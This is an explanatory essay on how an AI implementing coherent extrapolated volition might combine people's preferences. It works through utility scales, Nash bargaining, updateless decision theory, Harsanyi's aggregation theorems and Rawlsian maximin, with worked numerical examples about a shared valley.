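# Updateless choice and the veil of ignorance in combining many people's extrapolated volitions

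## Extrapolated volitions, utility scales and choosing a policy in advance

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal about what a very capable artificial intelligence (AI) should do on humanity's behalf. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published it in 2004. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, reflected more and understood themselves better, and would act on that instead of on their spoken requests. A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want under those conditions.

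People improved in this way may still disagree about what the future should contain, even if they know the same facts and have heard the same arguments. The AI has to act anyway, since leaving things as they are is also a choice. Some process must therefore turn many extrapolated volitions into one basis for action. The term "aggregator" refers here to that process or to the AI that carries it out. The aggregator might average people's wishes or look for the deal they would strike with one another, and it has to decide how much weight to give each person.

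The theory of rational choice might help with some of this. Some decision theorists argue that an agent should pick the plan that looked best before it learned its situation, and then keep to that plan. Some political philosophers ask people to choose social rules as if they did not know who they were. The two ideas look alike, so if extrapolated people would decide in the first way, perhaps they would also accept a rule chosen in the second, though testing this requires some setup.

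### What the 2004 proposal leaves open

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there, when it is in box B. Giving him box A would honour his decision but leave him disappointed, so Yudkowsky says that Fred's volition is for box B. Other cases require more extrapolation. In one, Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred he has not admitted to himself, though he sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified at the plan, and Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

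For humanity as a whole, the extrapolation also includes how people would have grown up together, and the AI acts where the resulting wishes agree. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia to which Yudkowsky contributed, gives two examples. After extrapolation, nearly everyone would want not to be killed by a machine that turns all matter into paperclips, so the AI should prevent that. People would probably still disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should leave those alone.

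Many questions fall between paperclips and pizza. For these, Yudkowsky says only that agreement depends on the strength and clarity of preferences as well as on how many people hold them, so a strong preference held by a tenth of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by six tenths. He gives no formula for weighing these factors against each other. He calls his measures of confusion and unpredictability ad hoc and expects to replace them. He also treats CEV as a first step, meant mainly for finding out what procedure people would want in its place. This only postpones the problem, because the first step needs a definite rule before it can report what "people" want.

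### Utilities and their units

Any formula will need numbers for how much people want things, and the usual source is the theory of choice among gambles that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, set out the result. If a person's preferences over gambles satisfy certain axioms of consistency, there is a utility function U such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. For a gamble that yields outcomes x₁ to xₖ with probabilities p₁ to pₖ, that expected utility is

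U(p) = p₁U(x₁) + … + pₖU(xₖ).

The preferences do not completely determine U. Any function aU + b, with a > 0, represents them equally well, and no other function does. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same way, since they put zero in different places and use degrees of different sizes.

Suppose an AI must settle the use of an empty valley for two people, Ana and Ben, whose extrapolated volitions differ.

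| Plan | Ana's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Forest | 10 | 1 |
| City | 1 | 6 |
| Half forest, half city | 6 | 4 |
| The same halves, with a badly sited road | 5 | 3 |

Ana's 6 means that she is indifferent between the half-and-half plan and a gamble with a 5/9 chance of the forest and a 4/9 chance of the city, because 5/9 × 10 + 4/9 × 1 = 6. Ben's 4 means that he is indifferent between the same plan and a gamble with a 3/5 chance of the city and a 2/5 chance of the forest. We can't infer from this whether Ana wants her forest more than Ben wants his city, because multiplying all of Ben's numbers by ten would describe the same preferences. To compare the two, we have to add an assumption that their choices among gambles don't contain, such as that the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes is the same for everyone.

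The formalism is also an idealization because, as Yudkowsky remarks, human psychology does not run on utility functions. Arbital describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms and mushrooms to onions. No utility function can represent those preferences. Assigning utilities to extrapolated people's preferences requires assuming that reflection has removed such cycles, or that the mismatch is small.

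### Pareto optimality, weighted sums and bargains

Some judgements don't require comparing utilities between people. An option is Pareto optimal if no alternative would make someone better off without making anyone else worse off. The badly sited road is not Pareto optimal, because Ana and Ben would both be better off with the road in the right place. The other three plans are all Pareto optimal, so we can't use this criterion to choose among them.

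When outcomes are uncertain, Pareto optimality can be judged before or after the uncertainty is resolved. Suppose the AI tosses a fair coin to choose between forest and city. Either result is Pareto optimal afterwards, because nobody can then improve Ana's position without worsening Ben's, or the reverse. But the toss is not Pareto optimal in advance, because its expected utility is 5.5 for Ana and 3.5 for Ben, and both would prefer the half-and-half plan, which gives them 6 and 4. Much of the disagreement about aggregation is over which of these two standpoints to use.

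The simplest way to choose among Pareto optimal plans is to multiply each person's utility by a weight and pick the plan with the highest sum. When all weights are positive, the winner is always Pareto optimal, because a change that helped someone and hurt no one would raise the total. With weights of 1 and 1, the forest scores 11, the half-and-half plan 10 and the city 7, so the forest wins. If we multiply Ben's utilities by ten, the totals become 20, 46 and 61, and the city wins. If we only double his original utilities, the totals are 12, 14 and 13, and the half-and-half plan wins. Each plan wins under some choice of Ben's unit, though nothing about Ben has changed. Moving the zero of his scale adds the same amount to every total, so it doesn't affect which plan wins. Equal weights therefore have no meaning until someone has fixed the units, and fixing the units has the same effect as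 fixing the weights.

Bargaining theory avoids the problem of units by using a different input, the fallback outcome (also called the disagreement point), which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. John Nash's bargaining solution picks the option with the largest Nash product, which is the product of the parties' gains over the fallback. Suppose that without an agreement the valley stays empty, which is worth 0 to both. The products are 10 × 1 = 10 for the forest, 1 × 6 = 6 for the city and 6 × 4 = 24 for the half-and-half plan, which wins. Multiplying Ben's utilities by ten changes the products to 100, 60 and 240 but keeps their order. Adding a constant to all his utilities has no effect either, because the fallback shifts by the same amount and his gains stay the same.

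The result then depends heavily on the fallback. If Ana already has a claim on the valley, and failure to agree would give her 5 and Ben 0, the city is ruled out because it would leave her worse off than no deal. The product of their gains is now 5 × 1 = 5 for the forest and 1 × 4 = 4 for the compromise, so the forest wins. Allowing gambles between plans makes the change less abrupt, since the largest product then comes from roughly a 54% chance of the forest and a 46% chance of the compromise. Ana still gains from her stronger starting position. In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky accepts that a badly chosen fallback could let a small malicious minority extort everyone else.

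### Choosing before or after the coin lands

This decision theory grew out of a puzzle that Nesov (2009) posed in *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, an honest being that reliably predicts people's choices, tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks you for $100. On tails it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. You learn all this after the coin has landed heads, and must decide whether to pay. (This version follows Dai's (2009) *Towards a New Decision Theory*; in Nesov's, Omega asks for the money on tails.)

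Take utility to be equal to money. Before the toss, the plan of paying when asked has an expected value of

0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = 4,950,

and the plan of refusing has an expected value of 0. After the toss the sum is much shorter. The coin shows heads, the $10,000 is out of reach, and paying is worth −100 against 0 for refusing.

An updateful agent uses the second calculation. It chooses the act that looks best given everything it has learned, so it keeps its money. An updateless agent uses the first calculation. It chooses the policy that looks best under its prior, the probabilities it held before learning the relevant facts, and sticks to it. A policy is a plan that specifies what to do for each thing one might learn. Even the updateful agent would have signed a binding contract to pay if offered one before the toss. Nesov rules this out by having Omega explain the game only after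 the toss. He adds that the deal will never recur, so the agent has no reputation to protect.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, call this way of choosing "policy selection" and identify the philosopher David Gauthier as a forerunner. They argue that the best policy is at least as good as updating, because the available policies include one that responds to every observation exactly as an updateful agent would. The argument is sound if policies are judged by the prior. But someone who sees that a coin has landed heads may ask why they should still judge by the prior, and Soares and Fallenstein's comparison cannot justify doing so without already assuming it. The same dispute arises when what a person learns is their own identity or values.

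Updatelessness is also separable from better-known disputes in decision theory. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) distinguish six theories along two axes. The first is what a choice counts as affecting. An evidential agent treats its act as evidence about the world, a causal agent considers only the act's effects, and a functional agent treats the act as the output of a procedure that copies and predictors may share. The second axis is whether the agent conditions on its observations. An updateful agent maximizes expected utility given what it has observed, while an updateless agent maximizes over whole policies without conditioning on observations.

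MacDermott and colleagues use a test case with two transparent boxes. The first holds $1,000. The second holds $1,000,000 if a predictor, right 99% of the time, predicted that you would take only the second box on seeing it full. All three updateful theories take both boxes, and MacDermott and colleagues calculate that an agent who does so has expected winnings of $11,000. All three updateless theories take only the second box when it is full. An agent with a binding commitment to do that, but who can still take the $1,000 if the second box is empty, has expected winnings of $990,010.

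How good an updateless choice is depends on its prior. One reader of Nesov's post proposed No-mega, a being that gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. Let p be the prior probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega. In advance, paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is the better policy only if p is below about 33%. Two updateless people with different priors can therefore adopt opposite policies, even if both know they are now facing Omega.

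### The veil of ignorance

A veil of ignorance is an imagined standpoint from which one chooses for a group without knowing which member one is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* contrasts the "thick" veil of the political philosopher John Rawls with a "thin" one. Rawls's choosers know general facts about people and societies, but not their own talents, class, religion or values. He argues that they would agree first on equal basic liberties, then on fair equality of opportunity, and would accept economic inequalities only where these most benefit the worst off. The economist John Harsanyi's chooser knows everyone's desires and circumstances, but not which person she is. Because she gives herself an equal chance of being each person, Harsanyi argues, she should maximize average utility. Rawls rejected the equal chances and, as Mongin and Pivato note, objected to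 using probabilities at all to represent this kind of ignorance.

Neither Nesov's post nor Dai's mentions the veil of ignorance, so the comparison with updateless choice is an inference. An aggregator that has worked out everyone's volition is in roughly the position of Harsanyi's chooser, who knows what all the people want. Choosing without knowing whether one is Ana or Ben also resembles choosing without knowing how the coin fell. But in counterfactual mugging, one person's utility function scores both outcomes, so the $100 on heads and the $10,000 on tails are measured on the same scale. Behind the veil, the expected utility averages Ana's utility, in her units, with Ben's, in his. With an equal chance of being either person, the forest scores 5.5, the compromise 5 and the city 3.5. This is the same order as the unweighted sum gives, and changing Ben's scale alters it in the same way.

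### Whose decision theory?

CEV involves two kinds of chooser, the extrapolated people and the machine that aggregates their volitions, and either could be updateless. Dai was writing about the machine, and his algorithm starts with a given utility function and searches for the output that serves it best. An updateless aggregator that uses the unweighted sum therefore plants the forest, while one that is just as updateless but counts Ben's utilities tenfold builds the city.

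Soares and Fallenstein are also concerned with the machine's own choices. In one of their examples, a blackmailer releases a virus that will cost an AI $150 million unless it pays $100 million. The blackmailer releases the virus only when confident that the AI will pay. An updateful causal AI pays once the virus has been released, whereas an AI that had settled on a policy of refusing would not have faced the threat. This is a good reason to care how an aggregator makes decisions, but it has no bearing on how much weight Ana should get relative to Ben.

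The people's decision theory matters at a different point, when the extrapolated Ana considers what she wants the AI to do. If she is updateful, she draws on everything she knows, including that she is Ana and loves forests. If she is updateless, she may stand by an arrangement that looked good from her prior even though it leaves her worse off now, like the person who hands over $100 after seeing heads. The AI's decision theory can differ from the people's. An updateful AI could carry out a bargain that updateless people endorse. It is also possible for an updateless AI to serve updateful people, who would each reject that bargain because they know who they are.

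## Averaging as if one had an equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi gave two arguments that a rational aggregator should add up people's utilities. His 1953 argument depends on a chooser who doesn't know who she is. The 1955 argument, which is harder to reject, uses only assumptions about rational choice and a Pareto condition, without a veil of ignorance.

### The impartial observer

When a poor person recommends an income distribution that favours the poor, others can't tell whether the advice is impartial. If the same person gave it without knowing their own income, that source of bias would be gone. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, finds two steps in Harsanyi's use of this idea. Harsanyi first equates an impartial judgement with one made in complete ignorance of one's own position, then equates complete ignorance with having the same chance of landing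 in every position. The second step applies Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which gives possibilities equal probabilities when nothing favours one over another.

But ignorance of one's position is not enough. If Ana imagined having Ben's income and house but kept her love of forests, she would still vote for the forest. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, therefore asks the observer to take on each person's attitudes and tastes along with their circumstances. Critics doubt that anyone can imagine having another person's values.

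For n people, the argument then runs as follows. To judge a plan x, the observer considers a lottery with a 1/n chance of living under x as person 1, with person 1's tastes, a 1/n chance of living under x as person 2, with person 2's tastes, and so on. Her preferences among such lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so she has a utility function V, and the lottery is worth

[V(x, 1) + … + V(x, n)] / n.

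Harsanyi adds a "principle of acceptance": when two gambles would both make her person i, she must prefer the one that person i prefers. In those cases V represents person i's own preferences. Since person i's utility function Uᵢ is unique except for its zero and unit, V(x, i) must equal aᵢUᵢ(x) + bᵢ, with aᵢ > 0. The plan is therefore worth

[a₁U₁(x) + … + aₙUₙ(x)] / n + a constant.

The observer chooses the plan with the highest weighted average, which is also the plan with the highest weighted sum if the number of people stays the same.

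The multipliers come from her comparisons between lives. Suppose that, on her scale, being Ana is worth 10 with the forest and 1 with the city, while being Ben is worth 10 with the city and 1 with the forest. Ben rates the half-and-half plan three fifths of the way from his worst plan to his best, so being Ben under that plan is worth 6.4 to her. The forest and the city then average 5.5 each, and the compromise wins with 6.2. Another observer might value being Ben at only 6 under his best plan and 1 under his worst, and she would plant the forest. Both observers use equal chances and respect everyone's own preferences.

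Harsanyi thought that well-informed observers would make the same comparisons, because psychological laws determine how satisfied a person with given tastes would be. Mongin disagrees. A Londoner may wish to live in Paris with a Parisian's tastes while a Parisian wishes for the reverse, even if both know everything about the two lives. Unless we assume such differences disappear, each observer has her own average. Mongin was not writing about AI, but CEV would have the same problem, because somebody would have to choose which observer's comparisons to use.

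The observer's average describes what Harsanyi calls "ethical" preferences, which are impersonal, as distinct from "subjective" ones. A man can morally disapprove of an unequal distribution that benefits him and still prefer it, or even fight for it, without contradicting himself. Yudkowsky's proposal, however, concerns what people would want. Ana might know everything, agree that an impartial observer would build the city, and still want her forest. If so, the argument may give the aggregator a standard to follow, but it does not show that extrapolated people would ask for that standard.

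### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's 1955 theorem avoids these difficulties because nobody in it has to imagine being anyone else. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain it with very little mathematics. In terms of preferences, the assumptions are these:

- Each person's preferences over gambles satisfy the axioms of expected utility.
- The social preference, meaning the ranking that guides the aggregator, satisfies them too.
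- If everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does the aggregator. If someone also finds it strictly better, the aggregator does too. This is a Pareto condition that applies in advance.

Everyone also uses the same probabilities. It follows that there are positive weights a₁ to aₙ such that the aggregator's utility function is

W = a₁U₁ + … + aₙUₙ + a constant.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove this for two people, using fruit as an example. Suppose Ana and Ben each receive one piece, and both like bananas best and coconuts least. On each person's scale, a coconut is worth 0 and a banana is worth 1. An apple is worth a to Ana, and a strawberry is worth s to Ben. On the aggregator's scale, a coconut each is worth 0 and a banana each is worth 1.

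Now compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives Ana an apple and Ben a strawberry, while tails gives them both coconuts. In the other, heads gives Ana an apple and Ben a coconut, while tails gives Ana a coconut and Ben a strawberry. Ana has a half chance of an apple either way, and Ben has a half chance of a strawberry either way, so both are indifferent between the tosses. By the Pareto condition, the aggregator is indifferent too. Setting the two expected utilities equal and doubling them gives

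W(apple, strawberry) = W(apple, coconut) + W(coconut, strawberry).

Next, suppose Ben gets a coconut whatever happens. Ana is indifferent between an apple and a gamble with probability a of a banana and otherwise a coconut. Ben doesn't mind which she gets, so the aggregator must be indifferent as well. W(apple, coconut) therefore equals a × w, where w is the value the aggregator puts on a banana for Ana and a coconut for Ben. By the same reasoning W(coconut, strawberry) equals s × v, where v is the value of a banana for Ben and a coconut for Ana. Putting the pieces together,

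W(apple, strawberry) = wa + vs.

Someone who cares about equality of outcomes will object to the coin-toss step. The first toss always treats Ana and Ben alike, while the second always leaves one of them with the coconut. Under the Pareto condition, the aggregator must still rank the two tosses equally, because Ana and Ben are each indifferent between them when judging their own prospects in advance.

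The proof assumes we can give Ana and Ben any combination of fruit, but in the valley both must live with the same plan. The theorem still holds there, though its proof is more abstract. The Pareto condition implies that the aggregator's valuation of a gamble depends only on the list of everyone's expected utilities. Tossing a coin between two gambles averages their lists, and it must also average the aggregator's valuations. Only a weighted sum of the expected utilities, plus a constant, has this averaging property for every possible mixture.

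The proof constrains w and v only to be positive and, on this scale, to add up to 1. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 meet these constraints, and so do 0.99 and 0.01. Each of the three plans for the valley wins under some positive weights, so an aggregator could choose any of them and still satisfy all of Harsanyi's assumptions.

Even the sign of the weights depends on which Pareto condition we assume, as Pivato shows in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*. If the aggregator only has to be indifferent whenever everyone is, some weights may be negative, so the aggregator might work against Ben's wishes. If it must also find a gamble at least as good as another whenever everyone does, no weight has to be negative. The weights are unique, apart from a common multiplier, if each person has a preference between some pair of gambles that leaves everyone else indifferent. If Ana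 had a twin with identical preferences, weights of 1 and 1 for the two of them would give the same ranking as 1.5 and 0.5.

### Mennen's application to CEV

Mennen (2013), in *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, uses the theorem to argue that an AI acting for humanity should maximize a weighted sum. His three axioms are slightly different from Harsanyi's:

1. Every person, and the AI, satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
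2. If every person prefers A to B, the AI prefers A to B.
3. There are some A and B such that every person prefers A to B.

The argument depends on allowing A and B to be gambles. Mennen has to show that the AI is indifferent whenever everyone else is, which is the condition Harsanyi's proof uses. Suppose everyone is indifferent between A and B but the AI prefers B. By the third axiom, there are options C and D such that everyone prefers C to D. Suppose the AI must then choose between A with a tiny chance of getting C instead, and B with the same tiny chance of getting D instead. Everyone prefers the first gamble. But if the chance is small enough, the AI still prefers the second because it prefers B to A, so it picks the gamble that everyone likes less.

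For example, suppose an AI in the valley cares about equality, so it scores each outcome by the lower of Ana's and Ben's utilities and maximizes the expected score. It must choose between a fair coin toss for forest or city and the half-and-half plan with the badly sited road. Whichever way the coin lands, one of them ends up with a utility of 1, so the toss scores 1. The half-and-half plan gives Ana 5 and Ben 3, so it scores 3 and the AI chooses it. Yet both people prefer the toss, which has an expected utility of 5.5 for Ana and 3.5 for Ben.

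The AI could avoid this mistake by calculating each person's expected utility first and then taking the lower of the two. The toss would score 3.5 against 3, so the AI would choose the toss. But the AI would then rate the toss above both of its possible results, each of which scores 1, which no expected utility maximizer can do. A preference for settling matters fairly by lottery conflicts with the first axiom in the same way. Mennen thinks giving up that axiom does not help for long, and he gives a three-outcome example in which people do worse under such a rule than under a simple sum.

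One commenter asked why the possibility of a choice that everyone dislikes should be decisive, since the AI might never face one. Mennen replied that it would be tempting to add a special instruction to do whatever is best for everyone whenever such an option exists. An AI with this exception would no longer satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. His argument is therefore strongest against people who want their AI to maximize expected utility and also want a separate term for equality, and weaker against people who never thought a group's choices had to look like those of one rational individual.

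Mennen argues that equality is good because people are averse to risk, and that their utility functions already include this aversion. He also discusses the "utility monster", an imagined being that gets far more utility from resources than anyone else, and recommends multiplying its utility function by a small number. This works only because the theorem does not fix the weights. As he concedes to another commenter, a rule that gives one person all the weight is also a weighted sum, so the theorem cannot exclude every bad aggregator.

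Real people often violate the first axiom, but CEV doesn't use their current preferences. In a note to the 1955 paper, Harsanyi allows readers to replace actual preferences with "true" ones, which people would have with perfect information, logic and care. This is close to an extrapolated volition, though Yudkowsky also requires that people understand themselves better and have grown up together. If extrapolation removes inconsistencies, the theorem applies more easily to extrapolated people than to the consumers Harsanyi had in mind.

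Mennen also assumes a fixed population with fixed preferences. He defends this partly by arguing that an AI whose goals changed with the population would be inconsistent over time. Such an AI would also give people a reason to create supporters, kill opponents or alter other people's values. Fixing the population on a particular date removes that incentive afterwards, but someone must still choose the date, and Mennen only tentatively suggests options, such as including everyone alive when he was writing.

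### Are these utilities a measure of welfare?

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark accept both theorems but deny that they support utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest total welfare. Harsanyi's utilities come from choices among gambles. Ana's utility of 6 for the half-and-half plan means that she would accept a gamble with a 5/9 chance of the forest in its place. The plan might give her much less than 5/9 of the welfare she would gain from getting the forest instead of the city, and she might value it at 6 only because she dislikes gambling. Weymark adds that the cube of her utility function would describe her preferences equally well, as long as we stopped using it to calculate expected values. The social ranking would then no longer be a sum of people's utility numbers.

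Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show why this matters for the distribution of welfare. Suppose everyone's utility is the square root of their welfare. If two people have 5 units of welfare each, their utilities sum to about 4.5. If one has 10 and the other 0, the sum is about 3.2. Harsanyi's rule therefore favours the equal outcome, although total welfare is 10 in both. This is prioritarianism, the view that a gain in welfare matters more when it goes to someone worse off. So the theorem allows concern for how welfare is distributed, provided that this concern matches people's aversion to risk in their own lives.

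Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, reply by taking up Sen's demand for an independent measure of welfare. They imagine an observer who ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare, and assume she can extend this ranking to gambles while satisfying the expected-utility axioms and the Pareto condition. By Harsanyi's theorem, her ranking must also follow a weighted sum of people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. If people's welfare levels can vary independently enough, the two sums can give the same ranking only if each person's welfare is a straight-line function of their utility. Anyone else who satisfies Harsanyi's conditions must then maximize a weighted sum of welfare.

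The square-root example shows why. Suppose two people can either have 4.9 units of welfare each for certain or face a fair coin toss that gives one of them 10 and the other 0. An observer who adds up welfare prefers the toss, because it gives a total of 10 rather than 9.8. But each person prefers the certain 4.9, which has a utility of about 2.2, to the toss, which has an expected utility of about 1.6. The observer must therefore either overrule a unanimous preference or deny that welfare and utility differ in this way. Fleurbaey and Mongin present this as an answer to Sen, but don't claim to have proved utilitarianism. They admit that the weights may be unequal, and a critic can still reject the Pareto condition or the expected-utility axioms for society.

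In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves instead argues that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" had no definite meaning when people compared the sizes of gains. On her view, Harsanyi was therefore free to use gambles to fix the meaning, and the dispute with Sen is about words. She agrees that Harsanyi's theorems yield only weighted utilitarianism.

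The objection is less serious for a CEV aggregator than for a utilitarian, because CEV aims to satisfy people's extrapolated wishes and need not measure their welfare. But it undermines one defence of equal weights. If the utilities do not measure how much people gain or lose, giving each a weight of 1 does not count everyone's gains and losses equally.

### Why Rawls chose maximin

Rawls also put his choosers behind a veil of ignorance, but he concluded that they would use maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst result is best. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he reserves maximin for cases where the choosers have no basis for estimating probabilities, care little about gains above a minimum they can be sure of, and face alternatives with outcomes they could hardly accept. He thought choosing the basic rules of a society was such a case, because someone who gambled on a high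 average might turn out to be one of the people whose liberty was sacrificed to achieve it.

With the utilities in the original table, maximin selects the half-and-half plan, because it leaves the worse-off person at 4, while the forest and the city each leave someone at 1. Both maximin and the sum require comparisons between people, but maximin depends on who is worse off and the sum on who gains more. If we add 10 to all of Ben's utilities, the weighted sums keep their order, but the lower figures become 10 for the forest, 6 for the half-and-half plan and 1 for the city, so maximin now selects the forest. Rawls judged people's positions by goods such as rights, opportunities and income rather than by utilities.

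Mongin and Pivato point out that one can accept some of Rawls's objections to Harsanyi without the others. An observer could refuse to treat ignorance as an equal chance and still use probabilities. If she puts the chance of being Ben at 60%, the expected values under the original utilities are 4.6 for the forest, 4.8 for the compromise and 4 for the city, so she chooses the compromise. Her probabilities act as weights, and another observer may have different ones. In counterfactual mugging the odds come from a coin that everybody knows to be fair, but no coin toss determined which person Ana would be. None of these writers makes the comparison, but an updateless chooser behind the veil would need some source for her prior, and being updateless does not require her to give everyone equal probability.

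Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, keeps the equal chances but changes the attitude to risk. She reaches a position between Harsanyi's and Rawls's that gives more weight to the interests of people who are relatively worse off. For example, an observer with an equal chance of being Ana or Ben might give 60% of the weight to whichever of them does worse. The forest would then score 4.6, the compromise 4.8 and the city 3. With 50% she would agree with Harsanyi, and with 100% she would be using maximin. Weithman, in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, objects that Buchak still relies on a version of Harsanyi's equal-chance assumption, which he considers untenable. If he is right, Buchak's argument and Harsanyi's observer argument both fail, but the aggregation theorem is unaffected because it does not use that assumption.

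## Striking one bargain before the choices are known

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the aggregator's choices satisfy the expected-utility axioms, and someone who cares about fairness can reject that assumption. A commenter on *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* imagines six people and an indivisible slice of pie. Rolling a die for the slice seems fair, but an aggregator that prefers the roll violates the axioms, as does one that prefers a coin toss between forest and city. The commenter thinks most aggregators violate the axioms and sees nothing inherently horrible in that.

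In reply, Mennen suggests dropping these axioms for the aggregator and strengthening the Pareto condition. Suppose people don't yet know which choices the aggregator will face, but can assign probabilities to them. He requires that, whatever those probabilities are, no other rule would give everyone a higher expected utility. He is fairly sure that this condition leads back to a weighted sum. The people comparing the rules can be entirely selfish, because each considers only how well a rule is likely to serve their own utility function.

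### Three outcomes and two possible choices

Mennen illustrates this with two people, here called Ana and Ben again, and three outcomes that have nothing to do with the valley.

| Outcome | Ana's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 0 |

The aggregator will have to choose either between A and B or between B and C, with a probability of one half for each.

A maximin aggregator chooses B in both cases, because Ana would get 0 under A and Ben would get 0 under C. Each person therefore gets 1.

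An aggregator that adds the utilities with equal weights chooses A in the first case, because A totals 4 and B totals 2. It chooses C in the second case for the same reason. Ana's expected utility is ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, and Ben's is ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2. This rule is certain to leave one of them with a utility of 0, but both prefer it to maximin before they know which case will arise.

Mennen compares only these two rules, but we can test the Nash product on the same numbers. Suppose that the fallback is worth 0 to both people and that the aggregator may use lotteries. In the first case, let q be the chance of A. Ana's expected utility is 1 − q and Ben's is 4q + (1 − q) = 1 + 3q, so the product is

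(1 − q)(1 + 3q) = 1 + 2q − 3q².

This is largest when q = 1/3, which gives Ana 2/3 and Ben 2. The second case mirrors the first, so Ana gets 2 and Ben gets 2/3. In advance, each person expects ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 2 = 4/3, which is more than the 1 they expect from maximin but less than the 2 they expect from maximizing the sum.

The shortfall comes from applying the product to one case at a time. We can instead apply it once, to policies that specify what to do in both cases.

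| Policy | Ana's expected utility | Ben's expected utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in the first case, C in the second | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| A in the first case, B in the second | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| B in the first case, C in the second | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| B in both cases | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Nash product now selects the same policy as the sum, giving each person an expected utility of 2. No lottery can improve on it, because the two expected utilities add up to at most 4, and two positive numbers with a sum of at most 4 have a product of at most 4. Maximin also selects this policy if we apply it to whole policies, since no policy can give both people more than 2.

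Ana's situation resembles counterfactual mugging. Compared with getting B every time, the best policy gives her 1 less in the first case and 3 more in the second, so she expects to gain ½ × (−1) + ½ × 3 = 1. Ben's calculation is the same with the cases reversed. Unlike the chooser behind the veil of ignorance, who had to average Ana's utility with Ben's, each of them averages only their own utilities, so neither has to compare their utilities or imagine being the other. But they must agree before they learn which case has arisen, or be willing to judge by their earlier probabilities afterwards. Once Ana knows that the choice is between A and B, she would do better with B, and whether she would still keep to the policy is a separate question.

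### Why the weights have to stay fixed

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proved the general result for two people in 2010. Suppose there are n possible choices, and choice j arises with probability pⱼ. A rule gives Ana utility aⱼ and Ben utility bⱼ in that choice, so in advance it is worth

a = p₁a₁ + … + pₙaₙ to Ana, and b = p₁b₁ + … + pₙbₙ to Ben.

A fixed-weight rule picks the option with the highest score aⱼ + μbⱼ, using the same positive number μ in every choice. One unit of Ben's utility counts as much as μ units of Ana's.

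Every fixed-weight rule is Pareto optimal in advance. Suppose another rule gave expected utilities c and d that were better for one person and worse for neither. Since μ is positive, c + μd would be greater than a + μb. But these sums are the two rules' average scores across the possible choices, and the fixed-weight rule always picks the option with the highest score. The other rule's average therefore can't be higher, so no such rule exists.

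Conversely, if lotteries are allowed, every rule that is Pareto optimal in advance maximizes a weighted sum with the same weights in every choice. We can plot every pair of expected utilities that some policy can achieve, with Ana's on one axis and Ben's on the other. A lottery between two policies is also a policy, so the plotted region contains the straight line between any two of its points, which means it is convex. The points that are better for both people than the rule's point, (a, b), form another convex region, and the two regions don't overlap, because the rule is Pareto optimal. We can therefore draw a straight line through (a, b) with one region on each side. The line can't slope upwards, or it would cut through the region of improvements. It therefore corresponds to a weighted sum with no negative weights, and no policy has a higher weighted sum than the rule.

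So far, this shows only that the rule maximizes the weighted sum on average. Suppose that in choice k, which has a positive probability, another option scored higher by h. Switching to that option in choice k and changing nothing else would raise the average by pₖ × h. But the average is already as high as it can be, so the rule must maximize the same weighted sum in every choice.

The line can be vertical or horizontal, in which case one person has a weight of zero. Suppose the possible utilities fill a quarter of a circle, so that Ana and Ben can have any non-negative a and b with a² + b² ≤ 1. Giving Ana 1 and Ben 0 is Pareto optimal, because any gain for Ben would lower Ana's utility. But the first small gain for Ben lowers it very little, so even a tiny positive weight on his utility would change the choice. A zero weight may also allow plans that harm Ben and help nobody, because harming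 him leaves the weighted total unchanged. *"Near" Weighted Utilitarian Characterizations of Pareto Optima* (2020) characterizes the Pareto optima exactly by maximizing weighted sums in several rounds.

The converse applies to a rule's results, not to how anyone computes them. Another commenter on Mennen's post considers a parliament in which delegates for different views bargain. If the parliament makes a Pareto optimal choice, maximizing some weighted sum of utilities would lead to the same choice, apart from complications with coin tosses. But the delegates never calculate that sum, just as a program that outputs 12 need not have multiplied 2 × 2 × 3. People who dislike adding up utilities can therefore bargain in any way they like, as long as they do it once for the whole policy.

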